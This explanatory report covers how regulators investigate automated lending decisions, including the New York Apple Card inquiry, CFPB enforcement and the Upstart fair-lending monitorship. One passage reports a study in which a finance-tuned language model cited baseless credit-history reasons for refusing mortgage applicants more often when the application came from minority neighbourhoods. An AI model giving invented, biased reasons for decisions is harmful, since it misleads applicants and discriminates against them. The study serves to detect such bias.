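# How regulators investigate opaque model decisions after public complaints

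## What happens after someone complains about an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that an employee makes based on a system's output. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, insurers to price policies and check claims, landlords to screen tenants, and employers to sort job applications. In lending and insurance, deciding whether to accept someone, and on what terms, is called underwriting. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fair Lending Model* that US lenders have been legally required not to discriminate for nearly 50 years, and have relied on algorithms for most of that time.

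A person who receives an automated decision usually sees little beyond the outcome. The decision is opaque when they can't see the reasons for it. By complaining to a regulator, they ask a public authority to investigate the firm on their behalf. The authority then has to establish how the firm reached the decision and whether the decision broke the law. These are separate questions, because a firm can clearly explain a decision that was illegal, and many decisions that look arbitrary from outside are lawful.

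### From complaint to outcome

In a typical but invented case, Nadia Cole, who lives in New York, applies online for a car loan, and the lender refuses her within seconds. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender has 30 days from her completed application to send a written notice of the refusal, called an adverse action notice. The notice must state either the specific main reasons for the refusal or her right to request them within 60 days. Nadia's notice lists two reasons, "length of residence" and "age of automobile".

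The reasons a lender gives for denying credit can look odd and still be acceptable in form. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, requires a lender to name the factors it actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but vaguer wording would not be acceptable. In a practice question in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Regulatory requirements related to adverse action notifications* (2025), "excessive obligations in relation to income" is a correct reason, while income too low for the lender's "internal standards or policies" is not.

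A lender can turn a score into reasons by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, which is one method the CFPB accepts. Suppose Nadia earned 8 points for length of residence, where those people averaged 30; 12 for the age of the car, where they averaged 26; and 40 for income, where they averaged 43. The gaps are 22, 14 and 3 points, so the lender lists length of residence and the age of the car in the notice and leaves out income.

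Nadia has a steady job and suspects that the lender rated her lower because she is a woman. She complains to the CFPB, but her complaint alone does not open an investigation. According to the CFPB's *Life cycle of an enforcement action*, staff first ask whether the facts, if true, would amount to a violation, whether the harm is large enough to justify the work, and whether a state or another regulator is better placed to act. A lone complaint may well stop there, but Nadia's goes further because eleven other people have complained about the same lender.

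The CFPB can next issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that it may use before any lawsuit exists, for documents, emails, written answers and oral testimony. It must tell the firm what conduct it is investigating and under which law. The firm can petition the agency's director to narrow or cancel the demand, and if the firm refuses to comply, the agency can go to court. The useful items in Nadia's case would be her application as the system received it, the version of the model in use that day, the lending policy, and a year of data on other applicants. Regulation B requires lenders to keep application records for 25 months. If a lender voluntarily tests its own compliance and corrects what it finds, the regulation also makes the test results privileged, but not the underlying loan files.

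US law defines discrimination in two ways, and what the staff look for next depends on which definition applies. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. A lender does this if it requires a higher income from women than from men for the same loan. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Suppose a lender rejects anyone who has had a six-month break in employment. The rule doesn't mention sex, but if 40 of every 100 women pass it and 60 of every 100 men do, women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate. In employment cases, a ratio below four-fifths is a common warning sign, although *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) notes that the federal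 employment agency calls that figure "merely a rule of thumb". A gap alone doesn't establish disparate impact, because the lender can answer that the rule serves a real business need. Its accusers can then reply that there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different rule or model that would serve the need about as well with a smaller gap.

Which definition applies depends on who is investigating. The CFPB dropped disparate impact from its credit rules in July 2026. Federal housing law and the laws of several states, including New York, still allow disparate impact claims, as the National Consumer Law Center notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumers' lawyers.

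The analysis uses methods from routine inspections. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a chapter of the agency's manual, examiners compare the files of similar applicants and add statistics where the data allow. They usually use regression, which estimates how much refusal rates differ between groups such as women and men after accounting for income, debts and other legitimate factors. The examiners show the lender their results, ask for an explanation, and redo the analysis if the explanation is sound.

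In Nadia's case, the regulators find no sign that the lender treats women differently. But the lender's logs show that an automatic rule had already rejected her application, because of missed payments on an old account with the same lender, and that the software then generated reasons from a score that played no part in the decision. This is a different kind of violation, because a lender that rejects someone under an automatic rule must disclose the factor that triggered it. The lender might still avoid liability by proving an inadvertent error, meaning an unintentional clerical or electronic mistake that happened despite reasonable precautions and that the lender corrected as soon as possible after discovering it.

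The CFPB may hear the firm's side before it sues. It can also close the investigation or agree on a voluntary fix with the firm, which it currently prefers when the firm cooperates. If it brings a case and wins, a court or the agency itself can order compensation and changes in conduct. In Nadia's case, the lender agrees to correct its notices and send new ones to everyone who received a false one. Nadia learns the real reason for the decision, but she may still not get the loan.

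### Why the reasons are missing

Nadia's case depended on a log entry that many firms would not have had. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) lists six kinds of opacity in algorithmic systems. The important ones for an investigator are secrecy, complexity and missing records, because each requires different evidence.

Sometimes a firm knows the reasons for a decision but keeps them secret, generally for commercial purposes. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property. Legal compulsion deals with this kind of secrecy fairly well, because the documents exist, people can read them, and a regulator can subpoena them. A firm can still hand over so much material that the regulator struggles to find what is relevant,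 which Cobbe and colleagues also count as a form of opacity.

Complex models are harder to investigate because they may weigh hundreds of inputs in combinations that even their builders cannot explain. A regulator who obtains the code may learn little from it. Data on the model's inputs and outputs helps more, as does the ability to run the model again. Investigators can then replay a past case by running the same inputs through the same version of the model. They can also look for patterns across thousands of decisions without understanding how the model reached any one of them.

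Sometimes the records investigators need don't exist because the people who design and run a system didn't think to write down how it came to be used as it was. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity". Investigators can't subpoena records that were never made, so they have to interview staff and piece the system together from whatever survives, such as fragments of code and deployment logs.

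According to Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, organisations tend to keep a decision's inputs and outcome but lose the record of which rule someone applied, on whose authority and within what limits. Reasons that a firm writes down afterwards may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell them from rationalisation. If Nadia's lender had not logged the automatic rule, its false notice would have passed as true.

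A legal duty to give reasons does not guarantee that users get an explanation. European Union law requires online platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they remove content. Brandes examined 25 such statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The proportion is only a rough guide because the sample is small and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding.

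Chien and colleagues report that firms often answer official demands with incomplete or inconsistent information, because their documentation is poor or because they are withholding something. It can be difficult to tell which from outside the firm, since an incomplete file looks the same in both cases.

### Who investigates, and what they can compel

The CFPB is one authority among many. Which of them takes a case depends on the country, the industry and the law at issue.

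| Authority | Example | What it can compel | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and insurance supervisors | New York State Department of Financial Services | Records and data, including in routine examinations | Required corrections, enforcement action |
| State attorneys general | Massachusetts Attorney General | Documents and testimony under state consumer law | Lawsuit, or a settlement filed in court |
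| Employment and equality bodies | US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Documents, testimony and access to premises | Conciliation, lawsuit |
| Data protection authorities | National authorities in the European Union | Information, personal data and access to premises | Orders, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Consumer agencies | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony | Orders, including bans on using a technology |

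European equality bodies, the national agencies that promote equal treatment, differ considerably in their legal powers, and these powers are of limited use without staff who can analyze a model. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) argues for giving equality bodies and data protection authorities enough funding to hire technical experts.

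Authorities differ most in whether they inspect companies routinely or wait for complaints. Financial supervisors can send examiners into a bank whether or not they suspect anything, while the EEOC relies almost entirely on people who come forward. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in US finance, and found that inspections worried firms more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said, "we go through fair lending exams all the time". The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the sample may lean towards people who take the work seriously. Supervision covers lenders, but not the companies that sell them credit scores.

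When a job applicant complains to the EEOC, the agency notifies the employer within 10 days and may offer mediation, according to its guide *What You Can Expect After a Charge is Filed*. If mediation fails, the agency can ask for a written answer and personnel files, visit the site, and interview ordinary employees without the employer's permission. The average case took about 11 months in 2023. If the agency finds reasonable cause to believe discrimination occurred, it tries to broker an agreement, and it can sue if that fails.

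Unlike a private plaintiff, a regulator acts for the public, can demand evidence before anyone has sued, and may change a firm's practice without getting the complainant any money. A private plaintiff sues for their own loss, or on behalf of a class, and normally has to file a case before a court will order the firm to hand over evidence, which is a serious obstacle when that evidence is inside a model. The award can also be modest. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an individual can recover actual losses and legal fees, but punitive damages are capped at $10,000.

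Some people must complain to a regulator before they can sue. Nadia could have sued her lender directly, but someone who alleges race or sex discrimination in hiring must first get a notice of the right to sue from the EEOC. The EEOC's *What You Can Expect After You File a Charge* explains that they must generally give the agency 180 days to resolve the charge. A worker can still go to court if the agency dismisses the charge.

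### What sets an investigation off

Nadia's complaint is the ordinary kind, in which one person writes to an agency and the agency acts if the facts or the numbers warrant it. Campaign groups also write in, usually about a product rather than a single decision. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center urged the FTC to act against HireVue, whose software assessed job candidates, and in 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union did the same over screening tests sold by Aon. The agency decides whether to take up such a filing.

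Press investigations work less directly. In 2018, journalists reported that Amazon had built a recruiting tool that marked women down. Chien and colleagues count such reports among the reasons states and cities began passing laws on automated decisions, which gave later investigators more rules to enforce.

Regulators also investigate without a complaint, and the public rarely hears about it. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes regular inspections of every bank that the state charters. In a single year, at institutions unconnected with the Apple Card, the department's examiners found and corrected poor staff training, weak checks on outside companies involved in lending, and too much discretion for the employees who judged applications.

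The well-known Apple Card inquiry began with a series of angry tweets in November 2019, but few cases start that way. Chien and colleagues searched for US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination and found 15. Their main table describes 13, of which only the Apple Card case started with a viral post. Public agencies brought four of the 13, and private complainants, including tenants, borrowers, job applicants and prisoners, brought the rest. The list is incomplete because agencies keep separate records and publish different amounts of them, but a longer list would be unlikely to show that cases normally start with viral complaints. People can only post about an algorithm if they know one was involved, and firms do not always tell them.

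## What did New York find when it investigated the Apple Card?

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. People applied on their iPhones and could use the card within minutes, and millions of Americans applied in the first few months. Apple designed the app and advertised the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman decided who got one and how much they could borrow. Applicants knew that an algorithm was involved in these decisions because customer service staff told them.

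### The tweets and the bank's response

On 7 November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the programming tool Ruby on Rails, began tweeting about his Apple Card credit limit, which was 20 times higher than the one Goldman had offered his wife, Jamie. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law treats most of what spouses earn during a marriage as belonging to both. He called the card "sexist". According to *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019), other customers replied with similar stories, among them Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose limit was 10 times his wife's.

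Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) gave her own account a few days later in *About the Apple Card*. She wrote that she had held credit in the United States for far longer than her husband, David, had no debts, had never paid late and had the higher credit score. When she asked about her limit, representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score". A manager, who said she knew about the tweets, then told Jamie that her limit would go up to match David's, again without a real explanation. Jamie took this as a sign that rich people nearly always get their way.

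Goldman reviewed both couples' files again and raised both women's limits within days. The increases don't prove that the original limits were discriminatory, since any bank has a reason to settle a complaint that has gone viral. But it is hard to see how the same credit file could justify both the old limit and a new one 20 times higher, and neither Goldman nor the regulator publicly explained the difference.

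The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises Goldman's New York-chartered banking arm, had opened an investigation by the afternoon of Saturday 9 November. Goldman said in its defence that an algorithm scored each applicant's creditworthiness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019), the department's superintendent, Linda Lacewell, dismissed that answer because the state's ban on discrimination covers algorithms too. PaymentsJournal reported that the department also used Twitter to ask anyone who had experienced discrimination to email it. Those who wrote in were therefore self-selected, and most were used to getting credit easily.

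### What the department examined and found

The New York State Department of Financial Services published its findings in March 2021, 16 months after the tweets. Its staff had read several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman and Apple, met their representatives, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. They had also obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied in the about 11 weeks between the launch and the first complaints.

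To check for disparate treatment, the department's staff looked for a policy or practice that held women to a different standard. They found no rule that gave women lower credit limits and no evidence that Goldman intentionally judged women differently. To check for disparate impact, the department's Consumer Examinations Unit, which specialises in lending statistics, ran a regression on the application data. The unit found no violation, and the department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The department also found that Goldman had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its lending policy and model.

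Finally, the department asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination. The bank could name the factors behind every decision, such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts, missed payments or use of existing credit. The decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy, and none of the factors was unlawful.

Goldman could therefore explain these decisions, although David had called the algorithm a black box. It gave the department reasons that its representatives had not given customers. The department criticised the companies for this. It found deficiencies in transparency and customer service and thought some of the confusion had been avoidable, but it did not treat the deficiencies as violations and announced no penalty.

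### Why spouses received different limits

Like the Heinemeier Hanssons, many complainants reasoned that the bank should have offered both spouses the same limit because they shared their money. The department called this a common misconception. A lender looks at each person's record of borrowing and repaying, and two people with one bank account can have very different records. In some of the couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. A single card gives a lender less information, even if its owner always pays it off in full and on time.

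A hypothetical couple, Ruth and Tom, pay every bill from a joint account. The mortgage and the credit card they both use are in Tom's name, and Ruth is an authorised user with a second card on his account. Tom's credit file contains years of mortgage and card payments, while Ruth's contains only the second card. A lender may give that card less weight because she is not legally responsible for the debt. So even if Ruth is just as careful with money as Tom, her file contains less proof of it.

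Carey Halio, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs Bank, gave this explanation within days of the tweets. In a statement that Wieczner and Morris quoted, she said that in many of the surprising cases the applicant's existing cards were supplementary ones on a spouse's account. The Apple Card did not allow authorised users, so spouses who both wanted to use it had to apply separately. Without that policy, many couples would not have had two limits to compare.

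Income is another possible cause. Wieczner and Morris suggested that a model based on individual income could penalise the lower earner in a wealthy household. But the application form asked for "all sources of income", including a spouse's, so a woman without a salary could report her husband's income. The department did not publish how many applicants understood this or reported a spouse's income.

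Comparing credit scores can also mislead people, because several companies produce scores, lenders add their own, and each weighs the same history differently. Apple now warns applicants that a score from a service such as Credit Karma may differ from the FICO score that Goldman uses. A wife who has a higher score than her husband in a phone app could have a lower one in the bank's system.

These explanations are plausible for most of the couples, but they don't fit Jamie's description of herself very well, because she said she had both the longer credit history and the higher score. Her file may have contained something she didn't know about or didn't mention. The department did not publish the reason for her limit.

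### Why Goldman did not have to explain a low limit

If Goldman had rejected Jamie, it would have had to send her an adverse action notice. Instead it approved her for one-twentieth of her husband's credit limit, and federal law does not require lenders to explain a low limit or a high interest rate.

For the customer, it is odd to treat a low limit differently from a refusal, because a mistake in a credit report can cause either. The department cited a 2013 Federal Trade Commission report which found that 5% of consumers had errors serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. Anyone can order a free copy of their credit report and look for errors, but a customer who doesn't know which factor lowered her limit doesn't know which entry to check, or whether the credit report was the problem.

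The department wrote that the laws against discrimination in lending need strengthening and modernising. It thought openness about credit terms helps customers trust a lender, but it did not propose requiring lenders to explain low credit limits.

### What Goldman and Apple changed

Goldman's first change, within days of the tweets, was to drop its rule that new cardholders wait six months before appealing their credit terms. The department took this as evidence that the bank could have handled appeals faster from the start. It partly blamed Goldman's rush to meet internal deadlines for the launch. The bank also seemed unprepared for its complex model to surprise some of the people it approved in minutes.

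The companies also published an explanation of how Goldman judges applications, including the data it uses and advice on improving the chances of approval. Apple still had a version online in 2026. It lists the credit score, the credit report and the applicant's reported income, and states that Goldman also uses other factors and scores not listed there. The explanation is useful to someone deciding whether to apply, but it would not have answered Jamie's question about her own limit.

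In June 2020 the companies introduced the Path to Apple Card programme for people whom Goldman had turned down. Goldman invites some of them to join and gives them steps to complete, such as paying every loan on time, reducing card debt or settling overdue balances. Those who finish get the card. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 (about 7%) had been approved. The department expected that number to rise soon, because the first participants were only then nearing the end and nearly a third were on track for approval within weeks. It published no comparison with rejected applicants who stayed outside the programme, so it is unclear how many of the 5,000 would have qualified anyway. The programme also doesn't help customers who have a card but think their limit is too low, which was the original complaint.

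Apple later let couples share an account. Co-owners can now combine their cards under one limit, and Goldman may consider both people's credit when setting it. This is closer to what the couples on Twitter had wanted, but it does not make individual decisions easier to understand.

### How much the finding establishes

Defenders of the finding can point out that the department could examine nearly 400,000 applications and demand the bank's internal policies, while the public argument rested on a few dozen stories. With so many applicants, even a small difference between women and men should be visible. If half of the applicants were women and Goldman refused half of all applicants, chance alone would produce a gap in refusal rates of more than about 0.3 percentage points only one time in 20. The department also had no obvious wish to clear Goldman, since Lacewell had publicly rejected the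 bank's defence at the outset.

Not every wife got a lower limit than her husband. Jen Wieczner, one of the two *Fortune* journalists, already had an Apple Card with a $20,000 limit when she asked her husband to apply. He got $7,500, although their credit scores were virtually identical and neither had any debt. One couple proves nothing about the model, but couples like this had little reason to join an angry discussion about sexism. Disadvantaged wives would therefore probably have been overrepresented in the replies to David even if the model had treated men and women alike.

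Critics of the finding also have a good case, because nobody outside the department can check the analysis. The department did not publish the outcome its regression measured, the factors it held constant, or the coefficients, which would show the size of any remaining gap between women and men. "Similar" results could mean that there was no gap, or that there was one the department considered too small to matter. Readers cannot tell whether the regression covered approvals, credit limits, interest rates or all of these. This omission is serious because the complaint was about limits, and a bank could approve women as often as men and still lend them less. The department may have withheld these details because bank supervisors usually keep examination material confidential, but a table of results for the whole group would not have exposed any applicant.

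The department also did not explain how it knew which applicants were women. Halio had said that Goldman did not know applicants' gender or marital status when they applied, so the department must have obtained their gender elsewhere or inferred it, perhaps from first names. If it misclassified some people at random, any real gap between men and women would look smaller than it was. The missing data on marital status also matter because the complaints were mostly about wives. If the model disadvantaged only married women, comparing all women with all men would understate the problem.

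A bigger difficulty is what the department meant by "equivalent credit characteristics". Suppose a bank gives a $10,000 credit limit to everyone with a long credit history and a $4,000 limit to everyone with a short one. If 70% of men but only 40% of women have a long history, the average limit is $8,200 for men and $6,400 for women. A regression that compares women only with men whose histories are equally long will show no gap.

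If the department made that kind of comparison, it has good evidence that Goldman did not hold women to a different standard, but much weaker evidence about disparate impact, because the rule about credit history may itself disadvantage women. David had made a similar point in 2019, when he told Bloomberg that the card's problem was "a gender-discrimination outcome" and not an intent, in remarks Banking Dive later quoted. The department could have answered him by publishing the average limits for men and women before any adjustment, but it did not.

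The department accepted part of this argument. It wrote that lenders may lawfully consider income, assets and credit history, but that these reflect a long history of discrimination. It also wrote that a lender who tests a new model on old lending data can carry old bias forward. Its finding that Goldman broke no law therefore did not mean that women and men have equal access to credit.

New York's report did not mention any search for a less discriminatory alternative, but it did describe an experiment with different data that Goldman ran in the months after the launch. Some applicants with little or no credit history, whom the bank would otherwise have rejected, could let Apple share their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file. Those who passed this second review got a limit of at most $2,500. Goldman ended the experiment after concluding that the data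 did not make its decisions more accurate. This is some evidence against one alternative, but Goldman judged the results itself, and other data would be a more promising substitute for a credit history. Regular rent or utility payments, for example, are closer than Apple purchases to the loan repayment a lender wants to predict.

The individual explanations are also hard to assess because Goldman gave them to the department after the complaints. The department did not say whether the bank had stored its reasons when it made the decisions, or whether anyone reran the applications through the model. Some of the explanations may therefore be rationalisations.

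David and Jamie, the couple who started the controversy, lived in a community property state. New York is not one, so Jamie's application cannot have been among those of the nearly 400,000 New Yorkers in the department's data. All Global News' *Apple Card Not Found to Violate Lending Laws, NYDFS Says* (2021) reports that David likened the department's report to a Goldman press release and objected that it did not address his family's case. The article is a rewritten news item and may not have his exact words. David was right that the department did not explain his wife's limit, but that does not weaken its findings about New York applicants.

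### The federal action of 2024

In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Goldman and Apple to pay more than $89 million over the card. The failures involved billing disputes and a plan for buying Apple devices in monthly instalments, not sex discrimination or credit limits. They affected hundreds of thousands of cardholders, according to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*.

Federal rules generally give a bank 30 days to acknowledge a cardholder's written notice of a billing error, such as a charge for something that never arrived, and 90 days to resolve it. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman covers failures from August 2019 until at least December 2021. In that time the bank was late sending, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 decision letters. It also failed to properly investigate tens of thousands of reports of unauthorised charges before holding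 the customers liable. In hundreds of cases it reported customers to credit bureaus over amounts still in dispute, which affected their creditworthiness and could have made it harder for them to borrow elsewhere.

Apple contributed to these failures by not passing some disputes on to Goldman. Cardholders could report a problem through an app, and Apple was supposed to send the report to Goldman. In June 2020, Apple added a second form that asked some of them for more information. If a customer didn't complete it, Apple did not forward the dispute, and neither company investigated. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple puts the number of lost disputes in the tens of thousands. Apple and Goldman also led customers to expect that they would automatically get interest-free instalments when they bought a device with the card, but customers had to choose the plan at checkout. For a time,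 Apple's website showed that option only in Safari. Thousands of customers complained about interest they had not expected.

New York had blamed some of the card's problems on pressure to launch, and the federal orders give details. Under their contract, Apple could seek $25 million from Goldman for each 90-day delay the bank caused. On 16 August 2019 a presentation to the bank's board described the disputes system as "not fully ready", though it identified no significant obstacle to the launch. The card went on sale four days later. Goldman was mishandling disputes throughout New York's investigation, but the department's report contains nothing about them. The department was investigating discrimination, and its regression on applications could not have detected a failure in how Goldman later handled disputed charges.

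Goldman had to pay at least $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, and Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty. The CFPB also required Goldman to submit a compliance plan at least 90 days before offering another credit card of its own. Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024) reports that both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, and that Apple said it strongly disagreed with the agency's account.

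The order against Apple lasted less than a year. On 22 September 2025, the CFPB, under new leadership, ended it and waived any alleged non-compliance. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) notes that Apple had paid its penalty and gives no other reason. The termination spared Apple several years of monitoring, and Apple was one of a series of companies that the agency released early, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* (2025). Goldman had not been released by July 2026, when the docket in the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* listed only the original order and the bank's consent to it.

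JPMorgan Chase was preparing to replace Goldman as the card's issuer in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave*. The federal order exempts any successor to Goldman from some of its requirements, including the requirement to credit the full disputed amount whenever the bank fails to acknowledge a billing error on time. New York's finding covers only applications that Goldman decided in 2019, so it does not apply to whatever model Chase uses to set limits.

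## How do investigators test a model they cannot read?

Investigators can learn a lot about a lending model without following its calculations. They can compare its decisions across groups of people, give it test applications, examine the information it uses, and read what the firm's staff wrote about it.

New York published almost no detail about the regression it ran on Apple Card applications. The fullest public account of such tests concerns Upstart, an American company whose model sets interest rates and approves or rejects applicants for several banks. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax and its statistical consultants tested the model as an independent monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2021) describes the methods, and later reports under the same title (Relman Colfax, 2022, 2024) cover the main results and the dispute that followed.

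### Comparing outcomes, with and without controls

The simplest test compares how often a model approves different groups. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into high and low score bands, then approves 80% of the high band and 40% of the low band.

| Score band | Men who apply | Men approved | Women who apply | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 400 | 200 | 160 |
| Low | 500 | 200 | 800 | 320 |
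| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 480 |

The lender approves 60% of men and 48% of women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.80, exactly the four-fifths threshold from employment cases. Relman Colfax used a stricter threshold of 0.90 for Upstart, because a lender can adjust an automated model and measure the effect more precisely than an employer can with most hiring tests.

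The number of applicants also matters. With 2,000 people, the 12-point gap is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 men and 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the gap would be only 1.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. In a very large sample, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Relman Colfax therefore investigated further only if a gap was both unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter.

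An investigator who looks only at approvals can miss unequal interest rates. A bank with a low maximum rate rejects risky applicants whom another bank would accept and charge more, so the same model can produce unequal approvals at the first bank and unequal rates at the second. If a lender advertises mainly to people it expects to approve, the data may also leave out people it would have rejected.

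The lender in the example would probably answer that women had lower scores. An investigator can check this with a regression. With sex as the only input, the regression shows that women are 12 percentage points less likely to get a loan. When the investigator adds the score band, the estimated effect of sex falls to zero, because the lender approves 80% of both sexes in the high band and 40% of both in the low one. The bands account for the whole gap, since women are 30 points less likely than men to be in the high band, and being in it raises the chance of approval by 40 points (30% of 40 is 12).

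The regression shows that the lender applied its rule equally to women and men, but not whether the rule is justified. The lender would have to show that the bands predict repayment. Suppose 5% of borrowers in the high band default, compared with 15% of men and 8% of women in the low band. The bands would then exaggerate the risk of lending to women. Even if the bands predicted repayment equally well for both sexes, another score might do so with a smaller gap between women and men.

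Relman Colfax did not control for credit criteria when it looked for disparate impact at Upstart. Ordinary credit criteria often cause gaps themselves, and controlling for them assumes that the lender has no better option. Controls are more useful when employees make the decisions and the investigator wants to know whether they treated similar applicants differently.

Evidence on repayment is incomplete too, because a lender sees only whether the people it approved repaid. If an earlier model rejected many people who would have repaid, the lender has no repayment records for them, and a new model trained on the approved loans can repeat the mistake.

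### Estimating race and sex

Outside mortgages, US lenders usually don't know their applicants' race or sex, so investigators have to estimate them. In the Upstart data, sex was inferred from first names using Social Security records, with a cutoff of 80% probability. Surname and address were used together to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of six racial and national origin groups. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group.

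These estimates were too unreliable for American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial applicants, so the monitor did not test for disparities affecting them. For other groups, classification errors can still hide part of a gap. If an investigator in the example misclassified 10% of the men as women and 10% of the women as men, the ratio would rise from 0.80 to about 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold.

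Systematic errors can also exaggerate a gap in approval rates. A method that relies on addresses to estimate race may be more likely to misclassify Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If these applicants have higher incomes than other Black applicants, leaving them out makes Black applicants as a group look poorer than they are and lowers their measured approval rate.

### Changing one thing about the applicant

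In a matched test, two people apply to the same firm with files that are alike except for the characteristic being investigated. A consistent difference in results over many pairs is strong evidence of disparate treatment, and investigators can get it without the firm's cooperation. The method is hard to use with online lenders because they check credit reports, which invented applicants don't have. It would also miss the problem with the score bands, since a man and a woman with matching files would fall in the same band and get the same answer.

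With access to the model, an investigator can resubmit a real application with one input changed. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) ran a similar test on language models, using two versions of real US mortgage applications that differed only in the neighbourhood, one mostly white and one mostly minority. In 7 of 15 comparisons, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history as a reason for refusal more often for the minority version. For Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, for example, the rate was 52.6%, compared with 45.9% for white neighbourhoods. The applications contained no credit history, so the reason was baseless for both versions. These results from language models don't show that lenders' own scoring models behave the same way.

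Replay can also make an important input look harmless. Changing the recorded sex has no effect on a model that doesn't use sex, even if other inputs disadvantage women. If a lender penalizes applicants when either of two factors is bad, an applicant with two bad factors will still be penalized after one is corrected. Changing one factor at a time would wrongly make both look irrelevant (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

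Some inputs cannot sensibly change alone. A credit card's balance and limit determine its utilisation, the share of the limit in use. An investigator who changes only the utilisation creates a record that no real person could have. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids this by treating all three as one block.

### Examining variables, code and documents

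An investigator can also check a model's inputs one by one for proxy variables. Some are easy to suspect from their names, such as the default rate at an applicant's school, which Massachusetts found in a student lender's model. But a name alone isn't enough to show whether an input is a proxy.

Relman Colfax used a simpler model to estimate how well each of Upstart's inputs predicted race. If an input had been a strong predictor, the next step would have been to retrain Upstart's model with and without that input, first on white applicants only and then on non-white applicants only. An input that still improves predictions within one group must be useful for something other than telling the groups apart.

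Age was harder to assess because many ordinary credit inputs measure time. Several of Upstart's inputs predicted well whether an applicant was at least 62. The monitor did not classify them as proxies because it found no evidence that they were useful solely or largely because they predicted age. Lenders often reduce the risk of inputs acting as age proxies by capping them, for example by treating every account older than 120 months as 120 months old.

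The main weakness of this review is that a machine-learning model can combine inputs in ways that reveal race even if no single input does. The monitor could not test the combinations inside Upstart's model, so it could not rule out proxies. Even without proxies, the model could still have a disparate impact.

Inspecting code is most useful for finding rules that programmers wrote, like the automatic rejection in Nadia's case. It can also show which step produced a decision. Upstart first checks whether the applicant meets at least one bank's minimum requirements. Its model then estimates the risk of lending, another program turns that risk into an interest rate, and a third rejects the applicant if the rate is above every eligible lender's maximum. A test of the risk model alone could miss a problem in any of the other steps. But inspecting the code reveals much less about the risk model,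 whose behaviour depends on numbers it learned from data. The code may also be a different version from the one that made the disputed decision.

Internal messages and policies can show why a firm chose an input, whether its staff knew about a gap, and which alternatives they rejected. Statistical tests cannot establish any of this. Documents can also undermine a firm's defence. Relman Colfax notes that a lender cannot plausibly reject a fairer model over a small loss of accuracy if it accepts the same loss in its routine checks.

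A written policy is limited evidence of what a firm did. Upstart wrote down its policy on age-related inputs only after the monitor had shared its results, and said the policy described its existing practice. Employees' messages can also mislead, because employees may avoid putting damaging facts in writing, and one careless remark may not reflect how the firm made its decisions.

### What prompted the Upstart monitorship and what it found

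In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, published a study of lenders that used education data. It concluded that Upstart charged borrowers who had attended certain colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students more than it charged otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. Five senators then questioned Upstart and other companies, and Senator Warren's office reported after a review that Upstart's model did consider an applicant's school.

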